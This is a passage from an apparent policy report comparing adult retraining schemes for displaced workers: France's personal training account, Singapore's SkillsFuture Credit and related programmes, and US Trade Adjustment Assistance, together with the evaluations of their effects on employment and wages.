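In 2025, courses in transport, handling and warehousing made up 40 per cent of the total, languages 11 per cent and computing 7 per cent. The ordinary car licence alone made up 23 per cent. Skills assessments were the next most common individual purchase, at 7 per cent, and cost an average of €2,065 for 20 hours.

Relatively few of these courses train someone for a new occupation. According to Capus, 17 per cent of courses in 2025 led to a full occupational qualification. Some shorter courses can also lead to a job. Lorry licences, permits to carry goods, private-hire driving permits and the most popular forklift certificate each accounted for about 2 per cent of purchases. Together, these and the full qualifications made up about a quarter of all courses. This is only a rough estimate of training for a new occupation, because some people take a full qualification to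 advance in their present one, while a short certificate in a field such as security can lead to a new one.

Some courses in the scheme are longer. In 2025 account holders bought about 14,500 health courses, averaging 462 hours, and 11,900 social work courses, averaging 470 hours. Each group made up about 1 per cent of purchases.

Driving licences attract the most criticism. Capus reports that people use their accounts for licences mostly in urban areas, and that many of them give personal reasons. Supporters reply that a licence widens the range of jobs a person can reach or do. Parliament used this argument when it extended funding to motorcycle and other licences from 2024, particularly to help young people. A laid-off worker who cannot drive may be unable to take a delivery job or one at a warehouse that no bus serves.

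The choices of France Travail's advisers support this argument to some extent. By the end of 2024, the advisers had topped up funding for 161,026 courses. Lorry driving was the most common field, with 10,184 courses, followed by car driving, with 9,731. Advisers consider how a course fits a jobseeker's plan to return to work, so they evidently thought a car licence would help some people. But neither their choices nor the user figures show whether new drivers found jobs sooner than similar people without a licence.

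The 2026 rules are partly consistent with the case for funding driving licences, since they keep funding for jobseekers and withdraw it from most people in work. However, the funding is capped at €900, and learners paid an average of €1,110 for car lessons in 2025, so a jobseeker paying that price would need another €210.

### What an average balance can buy

At the end of 2025 the average private-sector account held €2,414. For a laid-off shop assistant who wants a new occupation, that balance would cover almost all of the average course for a full occupational qualification, which cost €2,445 in 2024 and lasted 256 hours, or about seven weeks at 35 hours a week. Some occupations need much longer courses. Those in accounting and management on offer at the end of 2025 averaged 693 hours and €5,050, which would leave the shop assistant €2,636 short.

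France has a separate programme for larger career changes, the Projet de Transition Professionnelle (career transition project). Its courses averaged 947 hours in 2024, or about 27 weeks, compared with 104 hours for certified courses bought with the account. France compétences' *Le projet de transition professionnelle* (2025) reports an average cost of €30,057. Of this, €7,414 went on teaching and €19,385 on the trainee's wages. Most of the rest went on administration.

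The average account balance would leave €5,000 of that teaching bill unpaid and cover none of the wages. A worker on the higher rate could pay for the teaching after reaching the €8,000 ceiling, but that takes ten years. Living costs are a smaller obstacle for unemployed people, since many can draw benefits while they study. In 2024 jobseekers received some form of income support during 71 per cent of the courses they took with their accounts.

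Even 27 weeks is only about a third of the 20 months of training in Jacobson and colleagues' example of a displaced worker, but it is long enough to prepare for some jobs. The most common qualification in the programme is nursing assistant, followed by lorry driver and medical secretary.

The programme reaches workers with less education than the average employee. In 2024, 69 per cent of participants had the baccalauréat or less, compared with 56 per cent of private-sector employees, and only 8 per cent were managers or senior professionals, compared with 23 per cent. It pays all the wages of trainees who earn up to twice the minimum wage and most of the wages of those who earn more.

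The programme is also small and selective. A regional committee checks whether the plan is coherent, the course is suitable and there are real job prospects afterwards. In 2024 the committees funded 16,315 applications, or 75 per cent of those eligible. That was about one for every 85 courses people took with their accounts. Applicants must also have an employment contract, and they need their employer's permission to be absent if they train during working hours. The programme can therefore help workers who expect a layoff, but usually not those who have already lost their jobs.

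In a 2024 survey, 59 per cent of participants had a job related to their course six months after finishing it, 17 per cent had gone back to their old job and 14 per cent were out of work. About 94 per cent had obtained their qualification. More than half of those who had made the change earned more than before. These results are encouraging, but the survey had no control group, and the committees had already turned away people whose plans looked weak.

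### What happens after the course

The main evidence on the account itself is a survey by the labour ministry and France compétences, which in summer 2022 questioned people whose courses were due to end in November 2021. Of those who enrolled as jobseekers, 35 per cent had a job eight to nine months after the course. Of those who enrolled as employees, 26 per cent were still employed and had moved on in their careers, with the same employer or elsewhere.

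Of the people preparing for a certificate, 57 per cent obtained it, 7 per cent failed and 36 per cent did not take the exam. France compétences found that people were more likely to give up when the course was worse than they had expected. Others had unclear career plans, poor support from the provider or personal difficulties such as illness. Some had never been training for work, and according to Capus, the same survey found that 20 per cent of users had no career goal.

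The survey had no control group, so it cannot show how many of the 35 per cent owed their jobs to the course. Capus calls the account's effect on careers uncertain. France compétences acknowledges that few sources measure the value of the courses, and its review of the account cites no study that compares users with a control group.

The closest French study with a comparison group covers a different training programme for jobseekers, the large Plan d'investissement dans les compétences (skills investment plan), which the government ran from 2018 to 2023. Evaluators compared jobseekers who started vocational courses with similar jobseekers who did not train. Two years after starting, 45 per cent of the trainees were in work, 8 percentage points more than the comparison group. So about 37 of every 45 trainees in work would probably have had a job without the training.

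France compétences notes that even the 8-point gain is probably too high, because the evaluators could not measure motivation. The gain was 16 points for older jobseekers but only 3 for young ones, and it appeared larger for people with fewer qualifications. Trainees were also more likely to change occupations. However, their pay two years later seemed no higher than the comparison group's.

These results cannot simply be applied to the account, because its courses are usually much shorter. The evaluators also left out account courses that France Travail had not topped up. Those made up 95 per cent of jobseekers' account courses in 2024.

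## Singapore's SkillsFuture Credit and mid-career support

Singapore's government has several times compared the pay of trained adults with that of control groups, which France has rarely done. Those studies evaluate particular courses and hiring schemes, not the country's learning account, the SkillsFuture Credit. The credit is one of several overlapping kinds of support whose results are easy to confuse.

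### The credits and the schemes around them

The government introduced the SkillsFuture Credit in 2015. Citizens receive S$500 at age 25 to spend on approved courses, and this opening credit never expires. In 2020 everyone aged 25 and over got another S$500, which lapsed at the end of 2025. People aged 40 to 60 at the end of 2020 received a further S$500 with no expiry date, according to The New Paper's *690,000 S'poreans have used $500 SkillsFuture Credit top-up* (2024). Since May 2024 citizens aged 40 and over have also had a separate S$4,000 SkillsFuture Credit (Mid-Career) for a narrower list of courses meant to improve their job prospects.

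The other schemes pay part of a course fee, replace some lost income or subsidise an employer. The main source for the rules on fees and allowances is the Ministry of Education's *Career Impact of SkillsFuture Credits, Mid-Career Training Allowance and Level-Up Programme* (2025), an answer to questions in Parliament.

| Scheme | Who it is for | What it provides | Account? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SkillsFuture Credit | Citizens from age 25 | S$500, plus the later top-ups | Yes |
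| SkillsFuture Credit (Mid-Career) | Citizens aged 40 and over | S$4,000 for selected courses | Yes |
| Course fee subsidies | All citizens, with higher rates from age 40 | Up to 70% of the fee, or up to 90% from age 40 | No |
| Mid-Career Training Allowance | Citizens aged 40 and over on long courses | Half of recent average income, up to S$3,000 a month, for 24 months in a lifetime | No |
| Career Transition Programmes | People moving to a new field | Up to 12 months of training, with help finding a job | No |
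| Place-and-train Career Conversion Programmes | Jobseekers whom an employer hires for a new kind of role | Training in the job, while the state pays much of the salary | No |
| Jobseeker Support | Lower- and middle-income people who lost a job involuntarily | Up to S$6,000 over six months | No |

The two credits are accounts only by the OECD's looser standard, because the money comes in occasional lump sums. For some displaced workers, they have an advantage over the French system because the amounts citizens receive at 25 and at 40 do not depend on their work record.

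Most of the help with fees comes from the subsidies. For example, a 45-year-old taking a year-long, full-time course priced at S$10,000 would owe S$1,000 after a 90 per cent subsidy. Her mid-career credit would cover that, leaving S$3,000 in credit. If the course qualified for the training allowance, she would also receive S$2,000 a month, half her previous pay of S$4,000. A 35-year-old with a 70 per cent subsidy would owe S$3,000 for the same course, and the opening credit would cover only S$500 of that.

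The allowance covers part of the wages a person gives up to study, a cost that most learning accounts do not cover. It can last longer than the 20 months of retraining in Jacobson and colleagues' example, but it replaces at most half of the worker's income. It began in 2025 for full-time courses, and the government planned to extend it to part-time ones from March 2026. Citizens in their thirties do not qualify, but the government promised a similar allowance for lower-wage workers of that age from early 2026.

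### How many people use the credits

More than half of eligible Singaporeans aged 30 to 75 have used their credit since 2015, according to *More Than 1 in 2 Eligible Singaporeans Aged 30-75 Utilised SkillsFuture Credit* (2026) by SkillsFuture Singapore, the agency that ran the scheme until mid-2026. The comparable French figure was about 16 per cent, but over only five years.

People spent the 2020 top-up slowly until it was about to expire. About 690,000 had used it by late November 2024. By the end of September 2025, close to 800,000 had, or about 30 per cent of those eligible, according to the Ministry of Education's *Reasons for Low Take-Up Rate of $500 SkillsFuture Credit Top-Up* (2025). The share had risen to about 40 per cent when the credit expired, according to the ministry's *Data on Profile of Persons with Forfeited SkillsFuture Credits* (2026). These rounded figures imply that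 roughly a quarter of a million people first used the top-up in its last three months, compared with about 110,000 in the ten months before.

An expiry date evidently gets people to enrol, but it may also lead some to choose a course mainly to avoid losing the credit. It also takes away money that a worker might need more after a later layoff. The opening credit and the S$4,000 credit do not expire, so they avoid that problem.

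Take-up of the top-up in November 2024 was lower among people aged 60 and over, at 21 per cent, than among people in their forties, at 31 per cent, or most other age groups, at about 30 per cent. The ministry suggested that many non-users had trained at their employer's expense and that others could not spare the time. In 2024 employers sponsored about 241,000 people for training that the agency supported.

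Use of the S$4,000 credit is growing from a low base. About 80,000 people had used it by 30 June 2026, and more than 11,000 had received the training allowance, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *技能创前程进阶计划扩大范围 12月起新增140课程可用培训补助* (2026). People Matters, a human resources news site, earlier estimated that 2.1 million people were eligible, which would put take-up at about 4 per cent after two years.

In the first year, just over 36,000 people claimed a little over S$24 million, an average of about S$670 each. That is a sixth of the S$4,000, but with a 90 per cent subsidy it would cover the learner's share of a S$6,700 course. In the allowance's first three months, the government committed over S$30 million to about 3,200 people, or roughly S$9,400 each.

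The new credit coincided with a move towards longer courses. Over the same first year, the number of people taking career transition programmes rose from about 1,500 to 8,500, and the number using credit for full qualifications rose from about 3,000 to 7,000. The credit probably contributed, but the government also increased the number of career transition courses from 179 to 239 in 2024.

### Who the users are and what they study

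Official figures are a poor guide to whether the credit reaches low-skilled workers. The Ministry of Education's *SkillsFuture Credit Utilisation across Income Bands, Housing Types and Course Areas* (2026) states that the government does not track the credit's use by income or housing type.

The evidence is better on subsidised courses, which people can take with or without the credit. *Drivers of Skills Accumulation in Singapore* (Chia, Ang and Lee, 2025) matched a national survey with the agency's training records. Just over 30% of adult residents had taken a SkillsFuture-funded course. Compared with people in training generally, those on funded courses were more likely to have no diploma, hold a rank-and-file job and work for a small or medium-sized firm.

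In Singapore, well-educated adults are much more likely to take job-related training. In 2021, 79 per cent of degree holders had done so in the previous year, compared with 18.5 per cent of people who had not completed secondary school. The rate was 41 per cent among unemployed people and 64 per cent among people in work. Unemployed people's participation in training of any kind had risen by 16 percentage points since 2017, but most of the increase was in courses that were not job-related.

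The most popular training areas among credit users in 2025 were information and communications, food and beverages, and security and investigation. People aged 40 to 60 made up nearly half of those who had used the 2020 top-up by September 2025, but published figures on the top-up do not separate their course choices from those of younger users. The S$4,000 credit goes only to people aged 40 and over, and People Matters reported particular demand among the credit's early users for courses in artificial intelligence, cybersecurity and digital marketing.

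Workers can spend the S$4,000 credit on more than 7,000 courses, which makes choosing well difficult. In The Straits Times' *There are many SkillsFuture courses out there* (2026), Chua Yeow Hwee argues that greater choice has made the training market more crowded and complex. The government publishes learners' ratings of each course to help people choose. Ratings can help them avoid bad teaching, but a worker new to a field also needs to know whether employers will value the course.

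### The false claims of 2017

Fraudsters exploited both the credit and the grants for employers. In 2017 SkillsFuture Singapore found that about 4,400 people had claimed S$2.2 million in credit for courses they had not attended, or about S$500 each. Later that year it uncovered a fraud in which a criminal syndicate used nine business entities and false documents to obtain nearly S$40 million in training grants.

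In the larger fraud, which did not involve personal accounts, members of the syndicate posed as both employers and training providers, so they could invent the trainees as well as the courses. English training firms had a similar opportunity in 2001. Paying for training through employers does not prevent this kind of fraud unless someone independent checks that the training took place.

### What is known about the credit itself

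The closest study of the credit's effect on training is Sheng and Lin's *The Impact of Singapore’s SkillsFuture Credit on Training Participation* (2023), a survey of workers with different kinds of contract. It uses face-to-face interviews conducted between October 2021 and August 2022 with 4,333 people aged 25 and over in the labour force. Sheng worked for the Institute for Adult Learning, a Singaporean research and training body, and Lin for SkillsFuture Singapore itself.

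Workers on contracts of less than two years had 1.97 times the odds of using the credit that permanent employees had, after adjusting for age, sex, occupation and firm size. If 10 in 100 permanent employees used it, about 18 in 100 similar workers on short contracts would. Workers on longer fixed-term contracts had 1.74 times the odds of permanent employees. Casual workers, freelancers and other self-employed people were no more likely than permanent employees to use it.

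Sheng and Lin also asked who had paid for people's recent training, whether credit users would have trained without the credit, and whether their course was relevant to their career:

| Type of work | Employer paid for some training | Would have trained without the credit | Course relevant to career |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent job | 63.1% | 57.3% | 70.3% |
| Contract of two years or more | 61.0% | 55.2% | 50.0% |
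| Contract under two years | 47.8% | 45.6% | 57.5% |
| Casual work | 32.0% | 45.5% | 57.7% |
| Self-employed with employees | not asked | 72.4% | 68.8% |
| Self-employed alone | not asked | 52.5% | 77.8% |

The second column of figures measures deadweight. If each user spent S$500, an additional course would cost the state about S$920 for workers on short contracts and S$1,170 for permanent employees. Deadweight was lower among people whose employers were less likely to pay, which is what a portable entitlement should achieve. The credit seems to have partly made up for the lack of employer funding for workers on short contracts.

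The evidence for this is suggestive at best. Like the British estimate of deadweight, these figures rest on what people said they would have done. Sheng and Lin do not report how many users each group contained, so the percentages for small groups such as casual workers may be imprecise. They also did not compare training before and after the credit was introduced. Their categories include people on short contracts, who may be at high risk of losing work but are not yet displaced, and leave out the unemployed.

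Even where the credit increased training, the courses were not always useful. More than 40 per cent of credit users on short contracts did not consider their course relevant to their career. Sheng and Lin recommend offering skills assessments and professional career guidance alongside the credit.

Their study did not cover earnings. Sheng's *Evaluation of Adult Education and Training Programmes*, from the Institute for Adult Learning, describes an evaluation of the credit's effectiveness and outcomes that SkillsFuture Singapore commissioned. In September 2025 the MP Patrick Tay asked whether the government tracks what happens to credit users' employment, hours and wages. The ministry replied with job-finding rates for career transition programmes but gave no wage figures for credit users.

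The government also has a different aim for the smaller credit. According to the Ministry of Education's *Effectiveness of SkillsFuture Credit and SkillsFuture Programmes in Delivering Employment Outcomes* (2025), the S$500 is meant to encourage lifelong learning rather than to be immediately relevant to a job, and people may spend it on personal interests. It would therefore be unfair to call the credit a failure because a baking course did not raise someone's pay, but high take-up is not evidence of successful retraining either.

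### What the wage studies found

*Returns To Singapore Workforce Skills Qualifications (WSQ) Training* (2019), a study for the trade ministry by government economists Teo and Wen, examined a national system in which workers can take short modules and combine them into a qualification. In the year after training, people who passed individual modules earned 0.8 per cent more than their control group, while those who completed a full qualification earned 5.8 per cent more. On a monthly wage of S$3,000, these gains would be worth S$24 and S$174 a month.

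Among people out of work, those who passed a module were 3.5 percentage points more likely than their control group to have a job the following year, while those who completed a full qualification were 2.6 points more likely. A short course may therefore help a jobless person even if it adds almost nothing to the average trainee's pay. The result for modules covers people who passed them between 2011 and 2014, before the credit existed.

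A later study of more advanced part-time courses found larger wage gains. Khoo and Yuen (2024), in *Impact of Academic Continuing Education and Training Post-Diploma Programme*, matched graduates of these polytechnic courses with people who had similar education, employment and pay but had not enrolled, then compared how each group's earnings changed. After graduation, the graduates' wages were 4.6 to 10.8 per cent higher than those of the control groups, and their chance of being employed was 3.0 to 8.3 percentage points higher.

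The wage range may be too high because it leaves out results that were not statistically significant and covers only people who finished their course. The gains were also larger during the course, at 6.8 to 16.8 per cent, than after it. Some people may have enrolled when their careers were already improving. Few participants were in serious difficulty. In the 2019 intake, the average participant was 32, 89 per cent were employed, and 47 per cent already had a degree.

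The study most relevant to changing occupation is *Impact Evaluation of Workforce Singapore’s Place-and-Train Career Conversion Programme* (Zhang and Ng, 2024), which covers more than 17,900 people who entered these programmes between 2017 and 2022. An employer hires a jobseeker for a new kind of role and then provides training, usually for less than a year. Within monthly limits, the state pays up to 70 per cent of the salary, or up to 90 per cent if the person is over 40 or has been unemployed for a long time.

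Zhang and Ng, economists at the manpower ministry, matched each participant with people of the same age group and sex who had worked in similar firms and industries and had similar pay and employment over the previous three years. In simplified form, they then estimated

log(monthly wage) = person effect + year effect + (participant × year) effect + other factors.

The person effect removes differences that stay constant, such as ability, and the year effect removes changes that affect everyone, such as a recession. This leaves the extra change in participants' pay each year. Zhang and Ng confirmed that the two groups' wages had followed similar trends before the programme.

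Participants' wages were 2.5 per cent higher than the control group's in the year they were hired and 5.8 to 6.5 per cent higher in the next four years. Over those four years, the gain was about 7 per cent for people outside professional, managerial, executive and technical jobs and 5 per cent for people in them. It was 8.8 per cent for participants aged 40 and over and 5.7 per cent for younger ones.

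These differences matter because less-skilled and older workers are often the hardest to help through retraining. Zhang and Ng suggest that the higher salary subsidy encouraged firms to hire older workers away from jobs with poorer prospects. Yet between 74 and 92 per cent of each year's participants went into professional, managerial, executive or technical roles, so most places went to the group that gained less.

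The study has two weaknesses that may make the programme look better than it is. Zhang and Ng excluded participants with less than three months of employment records at the new firm, which removes some of the placements that failed early. They also did not limit the control group for wages to people who had changed jobs, so part of the wage gain may come from moving to a new employer and not from the training. For employment, they compared participants with people starting new jobs, and found that 90.3 per cent of participants were employed after 24 months, compared with 86.6 per cent of the control group.

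These three studies cannot show the effect of the credit, because each compares people who completed a course or joined a programme with people who did not. Some participants may have used credit towards a fee, but a study of the credit would have to compare similar people with and without access to it. The place-and-train results are even less informative about individual accounts, since the worker starts with a job offer and the employer receives the subsidy.

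Chia, Ang and Lee found much less benefit when they looked at all kinds of structured training together. They followed 2,004 people interviewed in both 2017 and 2021 and compared each full-time employee's pay in the two years. Training was associated with wage differences of only 0.1 to 0.4 per cent, none statistically significant. This is consistent with the 5.8 per cent gain from a full qualification, because "structured training" included seminars and lessons from a supervisor. The researchers also controlled for people's qualifications and the demands of their jobs, which excludes any gain from earning a qualification or moving to a more demanding job.

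Workers without a diploma reported better job security and prospects after training that their employer required. These benefits matter to the workers, but people who keep their job after training have not faced the difficulty of finding a new one.

### Job placement and lower pay

Career transition programmes train people and then help them look for work. In a September 2025 answer covering June 2022 to December 2024, the Ministry of Education said that about 55 per cent of almost 4,300 previously unemployed trainees found jobs within six months of finishing. SkillsFuture Singapore later reported that 51 per cent of all 15,000 people who had finished by June 2025, including those who already had jobs, had moved into new roles or employment.

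Neither figure has a control group. Many laid-off workers in Singapore find jobs without a long course. Those who found new work in 2025 took about 2.6 months on average, according to the Ministry of Manpower's *Written Answer to PQ on Re-entry for retrenched workers* (2026). Career transition trainees may have had worse prospects from the start, so the programmes could still have helped them.

In August 2026 the MP Hamid Razak asked whether the government tracks how many mid-career people move into lower-paid or entry-level jobs after publicly supported training. The Ministry of Manpower's *Written Answer to PQ on Effectiveness of SkillsFuture programmes* (2026) gives no such number for career transition programmes. The ministry acknowledges that some people take a pay cut when they enter a new field and argues that they may do better in the long run.

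The ministry reported that about seven in ten participants in place-and-train programmes earned more than in their last job, and about nine in ten stayed employed for at least 24 months. The employment figure is less impressive than it seems, because 86.6 per cent of Zhang and Ng's control group were also in work at 24 months.

The programmes differ in who bears the risk that training will not lead to a job. In a place-and-train programme, an employer has already decided that the worker is worth hiring, while a worker who spends a credit on a career transition course has no such assurance. But because place-and-train programmes depend on whom firms choose to hire, they may miss the displaced workers who most need help.

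### Help for people who have lost their jobs

In April 2025, Singapore introduced SkillsFuture Jobseeker Support, a separate payment for people who lose their jobs involuntarily. Applicants must have earned an average of S$5,000 a month or less and live in a home below a set property value, according to Workforce Singapore's *Lower- and Middle-Income involuntarily unemployed can apply for SkillsFuture Jobseeker Support Scheme* (2025). The scheme covers redundancy, business closure, dismissal, and job loss through illness or injury, so its users include people other than displaced workers.

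Between April and August 2025 more than 7,200 people applied and the government approved almost 2,900, or 40 per cent, as The Star's *Over 7,200 Singaporeans apply for Jobseeker Support scheme* (2025) reported. A main reason for rejection was that applicants had not lost their jobs involuntarily. By the end of the year the scheme had helped more than 3,500 people, over 1,800 of whom had since found new roles, according to the Ministry of Manpower (2026). The payment gives people time to look for a suitable job, but it is not a training grant.

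Many displaced professionals earn too much to qualify. About 4,200 resident professionals, managers, executives and technicians aged 45 to 59 were laid off in 2025, up from 3,200 the year before. The Ministry of Manpower's *Written Answer to PQ on Retrenched resident PMETs aged 45 to 59* (2026) estimates that only about 20 per cent of such workers laid off in 2023 and 2024 would have qualified. Of those laid off in 2025, 48.5 per cent were back in work within six months. These older professionals can still use the S$4,000 credit and the training allowance, but the published figures do not show how many do.

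Laid-off workers also get help finding a job, and some get it early. The Ministry of Manpower's *Written Answer to PQ on Earlier employment facilitation for retrenched workers* (2026) covers only firms that reported layoffs in 2025 before the affected employees' last working day. Of these firms, 74 per cent offered job-search help, through a government taskforce or their own arrangements, and 82 per cent of laid-off workers in those firms received it.

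### The 2026 merger and the new AI courses

On 1 July 2026 the government formed the Skills and Workforce Development Agency by merging SkillsFuture Singapore with Workforce Singapore, which had run job-matching and place-and-train programmes. The merger reversed a 2016 split, in which the government moved training under the education ministry and left employment services with the manpower ministry.

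*Speech at Second Reading of Skills and Workforce Development Agency (SWDA) Bill* (Tan, 2026) gives the manpower minister's reasons for the merger. Technology was changing faster than in 2016, the population was ageing, and workers had to deal with two agencies to get training and a job. The new agency would offer career guidance, courses and job matching in one place, including an AI careers adviser called Career Kaki. The useful change for displaced workers would be getting advice on which jobs are available before they choose a course. It is too early to know whether the merger has improved workers' chances of finding a job.

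In September 2026 the agency launched a list of more than 200 AI courses from about 30 providers. The journalist Sue-Ann Tan (2026) reported in *Singapore launches over 200 AI courses, new skills centre* that citizens aged 18 and over who attend one of these courses can get six months' free use of a paid AI tool such as ChatGPT Plus or Google AI Pro. A 12-question online quiz helps people judge how ready they are to use AI and recommends courses. Some courses teach people to use AI in their current jobs, while others prepare them for more specialised roles.

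The agency also extended the S$4,000 credit to 140 more courses from 1 December 2026. CNA's *SkillsFuture mid-career support to cover 140 more training programmes* (2026) describes the additions as help for people who want to enter technology, finance, and maritime and offshore work. According to Lianhe Zaobao, about 80 of them are full Workforce Skills Qualifications in various industries, the type of course that Teo and Wen linked to a 5.8 per cent wage gain. Government agencies responsible for the three industries back the other 60 or so, which include a programme that combines intensive technology training with job placement.

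## Trade Adjustment Assistance in the United States

Trade Adjustment Assistance offered displaced workers up to two years of free training and an income while they studied, far more than the British, French or Singaporean accounts offered. Congress created it in 1962 and let it lapse in 2022. The two largest recent evaluations of its effect on earnings reached opposite conclusions.

### From a petition to a course

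A petition for Trade Adjustment Assistance had to come from three or more workers, their employer, a union or a state career centre, within a year of the layoffs. Hyman (2018) calculated in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* that groups of workers had filed 38 per cent of petitions since 1974 and employers 36 per cent.

An investigator at the U.S. Department of Labor then decided whether trade had caused the layoffs. The investigator could subpoena company records and had to establish that imports had cut the firm's sales, that the firm had moved production abroad, or that it was a supplier or customer of such a firm. Congress added the third ground in 2002. Approval covered everyone the plant laid off from about a year before the petition until two years after the decision, no matter who had filed.

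*Estimated Impacts for Participants in the Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) Program* (Schochet, D'Amico and colleagues, 2012) describes the benefits available to workers under the 2002 law. The programme paid for up to two years of vocational training, and for basic education first if a worker needed it. Once ordinary unemployment benefit ran out, usually after 26 weeks, the programme paid the same weekly amount for another 26 weeks. People in training could get a further 52 weeks, for two years of income in all, and those taking remedial courses could get 26 more. Officials could waive the training requirement for the first 26 weeks of extra payments, so some people received money without training.

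Workers chose where to train, but state staff usually had to approve the plan. Between 2001 and 2016, the median cost was about $7,500 a year for the course and $15,000 a year for income support, or roughly $45,000 over two years. That was less than the $71,000 investment in Jacobson and colleagues' worked example, but much closer to it than an account holding a few thousand euros.

### Jobs lost to automation

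Automation alone did not qualify workers for Trade Adjustment Assistance. If a factory replaced workers with machines while its sales held up and its production stayed in the country, investigators normally had no grounds to approve their claim. The Century Foundation, a think tank, therefore proposed extending the programme to jobs lost to technology. Workers outside the programme could still ask a job centre for an Individual Training Account voucher.

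In practice, it was hard to tell whether trade or technology had caused a layoff. A manufacturer losing orders to cheaper imports may install machines to cut its costs, so both contribute to its workers losing their jobs. Hyman points out that the borderline petitions may include many such layoffs. The programme's results may therefore provide some evidence about automation, but the evaluations do not separate workers displaced by machines from those displaced by imports.

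### How many workers it reached

The programme helped nobody for more than six years, until the first approvals came in November 1969. Leibenluft (2026), in *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers*, reports that the tariff commission rejected the first 26 applications because Congress had written a strict test and the commission interpreted it even more strictly.

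Congress loosened the eligibility test in 1974, and 1.3 million workers qualified between 1975 and 1981, nearly 700,000 of them in 1980. In 1981 Congress cut the payments, and the Reagan administration judged petitions more strictly. The approval rate fell from 81 per cent in 1980 to below 15 per cent in 1981 and 1982. Far fewer workers then applied, and one expert thought many workers believed the programme had closed.

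In 2009 Congress opened the program to service workers for the first time and extended income support for people in training to as much as two and a half years. About 280,000 workers qualified in fiscal year 2010, the most since 1980, partly because of the recession. The recession also made training harder to get. *The Evaluation of the Trade Adjustment Assistance Program* (D'Amico and Schochet, 2012) reports that unemployed people were crowding into community colleges just as states cut the colleges' budgets. Workers often faced long waiting lists, particularly for health courses.

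The programme covered few workers even when it was running normally. Between 2004 and 2006 it covered an average of about 130,000 workers a year, and fewer than 50,000 a year entered training. Leibenluft compares this with an estimate by the economists David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson that Chinese competition cost the United States as many as two million jobs in the early to mid-2000s. Because that estimate is a total over several years, comparing it directly with the annual figures would exaggerate the shortfall. But even over ten years at the same pace, the programme would have covered only 1.3 million workers, including some who lost their jobs to trade with countries other than China, and fewer than 500,000 would have entered training.

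D'Amico and Schochet found that only about half of the workers eligible under approved petitions received a substantial benefit, such as income support or training. About half of those participants, or a quarter of all eligible workers, took a course paid for by the programme. Participation was 30 per cent or less in some states and above 80 per cent in others, which suggests that local administration made a large difference.

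Among eligible workers who did not apply, 36 per cent said they had found a job, and 38 per cent did not know enough about the programme or how to apply. State agencies had to get workers' names from the employer and write to each worker, and some letters went out long after the layoffs. On average, trainees started their course 32 weeks after claiming unemployment benefit, a delay that French account holders with enough credit can avoid.

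### Who took part

The programme served many of the people whom general learning accounts struggle to attract. According to D'Amico and Schochet, eligible workers were older and less educated than other jobseekers. They had typically spent many years in a full-time job that paid well for someone with their schooling, and they were more likely to live outside metropolitan areas. The eligible workers most likely to participate were women, older people and the less educated, but younger participants were the most likely to train.

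Hyman describes workers whose employers were named in a petition, approved or not, slightly differently. They were mostly middle-aged, and their rates of high school and college graduation were close to the national averages of about 80 and 25 per cent. The two descriptions are compatible because Hyman compares these workers with the whole population, not with other jobseekers. The education figures are also less certain than they look, because the Census Bureau had schooling records for only about one worker in six and estimated the rest.

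These workers earned an average of $26,880 a year, in 2010 dollars, before the layoff. The average for all applicants was higher, because Hyman left out anyone who earned $50,000 or more to exclude managers and others unlikely to retrain.

Over 85 per cent of trainees said their goal was a new career, and only 9 per cent wanted to improve their skills in their existing occupation. Just over half studied at a community college or other two-year college. Women tended to train for health care and office work, and men for repair, transport and production.

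### Participants matched with other unemployed workers

Critics of the programme usually cite the evaluation that the Department of Labor commissioned from Schochet, D'Amico and colleagues at Mathematica Policy Research and Social Policy Research Associates. The researchers could not assign workers to the programme at random because the law entitled every eligible worker to help. Instead, they built a comparison group from people who had claimed unemployment benefit after losing manufacturing jobs in the same areas at about the same time, but who did not qualify for the programme.

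The researchers used propensity score matching. They estimated each person's probability of being a participant from characteristics including age, schooling, health, previous pay, years in the job and local unemployment, then compared participants with non-participants who had similar estimated probabilities. After matching, the two groups were closely alike on all of these characteristics. The final interviews were completed by 2,054 participants and 1,796 comparison workers, most of whom had lost their jobs in 2005 or 2006.

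The programme greatly increased training. About 66 per cent of participants took some education or training, compared with 27 per cent of the comparison group, and participants spent an average of 49 weeks on it, compared with 6. Half of them gained a credential. Their earnings, in 2006 dollars, were nevertheless lower in every year:

| Year after claiming unemployment benefit | Participants | Comparison group | Difference |
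|---|---|---|---|
| First | $3,053 | $15,728 | −$12,674 |
| Second | $9,574 | $22,561 | −$12,987 |
| Third | $13,548 | $20,999 | −$7,451 |
| Fourth | $15,917 | $19,189 | −$3,273 |

A large earnings gap in the first two years is to be expected, since people in full-time courses are not earning. Disappointingly, participants' earnings had still not caught up in the fourth year, although they were working almost as many weeks. Of those who had trained for an occupation and had a job by then, 37 per cent were working in that occupation. They earned $5,000 to $6,000 a year more than trainees working in other fields, but they may have been stronger candidates to begin with.

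D'Amico and Schochet used these results to estimate a net social loss of $53,802 per participant. Participants lost $26,837, because their benefits did not make up for lower earnings, and everyone else lost $26,965. Income support does not affect the social total because it is a transfer from taxpayers to participants. Most of the loss comes from work participants missed while in the programme and their lower earnings afterwards. The rest is mainly the cost of courses and administration.

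A four-year calculation like this includes nearly all the costs of retraining but only the early part of any benefits. To be better off over their lifetimes, participants would have needed to earn at least $2,124 a year more than the comparison group from the fifth year until retirement. That was possible, but in the fourth year they were still earning less. The calculation also leaves out any political support for freer trade that the programme helped to win. D'Amico and Schochet think even a modest contribution to that support would outweigh the costs.

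The recession that began in December 2007 complicates the comparison. Many comparison workers had found jobs before it started, while about half of the trainees finished their courses after it had begun. Among people who claimed unemployment benefit in 2006 or later, participants and comparison workers had similar earnings in the fourth year. These participants did no better than participants who had claimed earlier, but the gap closed because the later comparison workers also had to look for jobs in the recession.

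Results also varied by age and by whether participants trained. Those under 30 had caught up with their comparison group by the middle of the third year, but older groups remained behind throughout. People who took income support without training did worse than trainees. Schochet and colleagues suspect that the payments encouraged some of them to stay out of work longer without searching any harder.

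### Lenient and strict investigators

To get closer to random assignment, Hyman used differences among the Department of Labor investigators who reviewed petitions. Supervisors assigned petitions mainly according to who had time to take them, and some investigators approved far more cases than others in the same industry. Two similar groups of laid-off workers could therefore have different chances of approval depending on which investigator handled their petition.

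For each petition, Hyman measured the investigator's leniency as the share of all their other cases that they had approved. He then compared the later earnings of workers whose cases had gone to more and less lenient investigators. In its simplest form, the calculation is

effect of approval = difference in average earnings / difference in approval rate.

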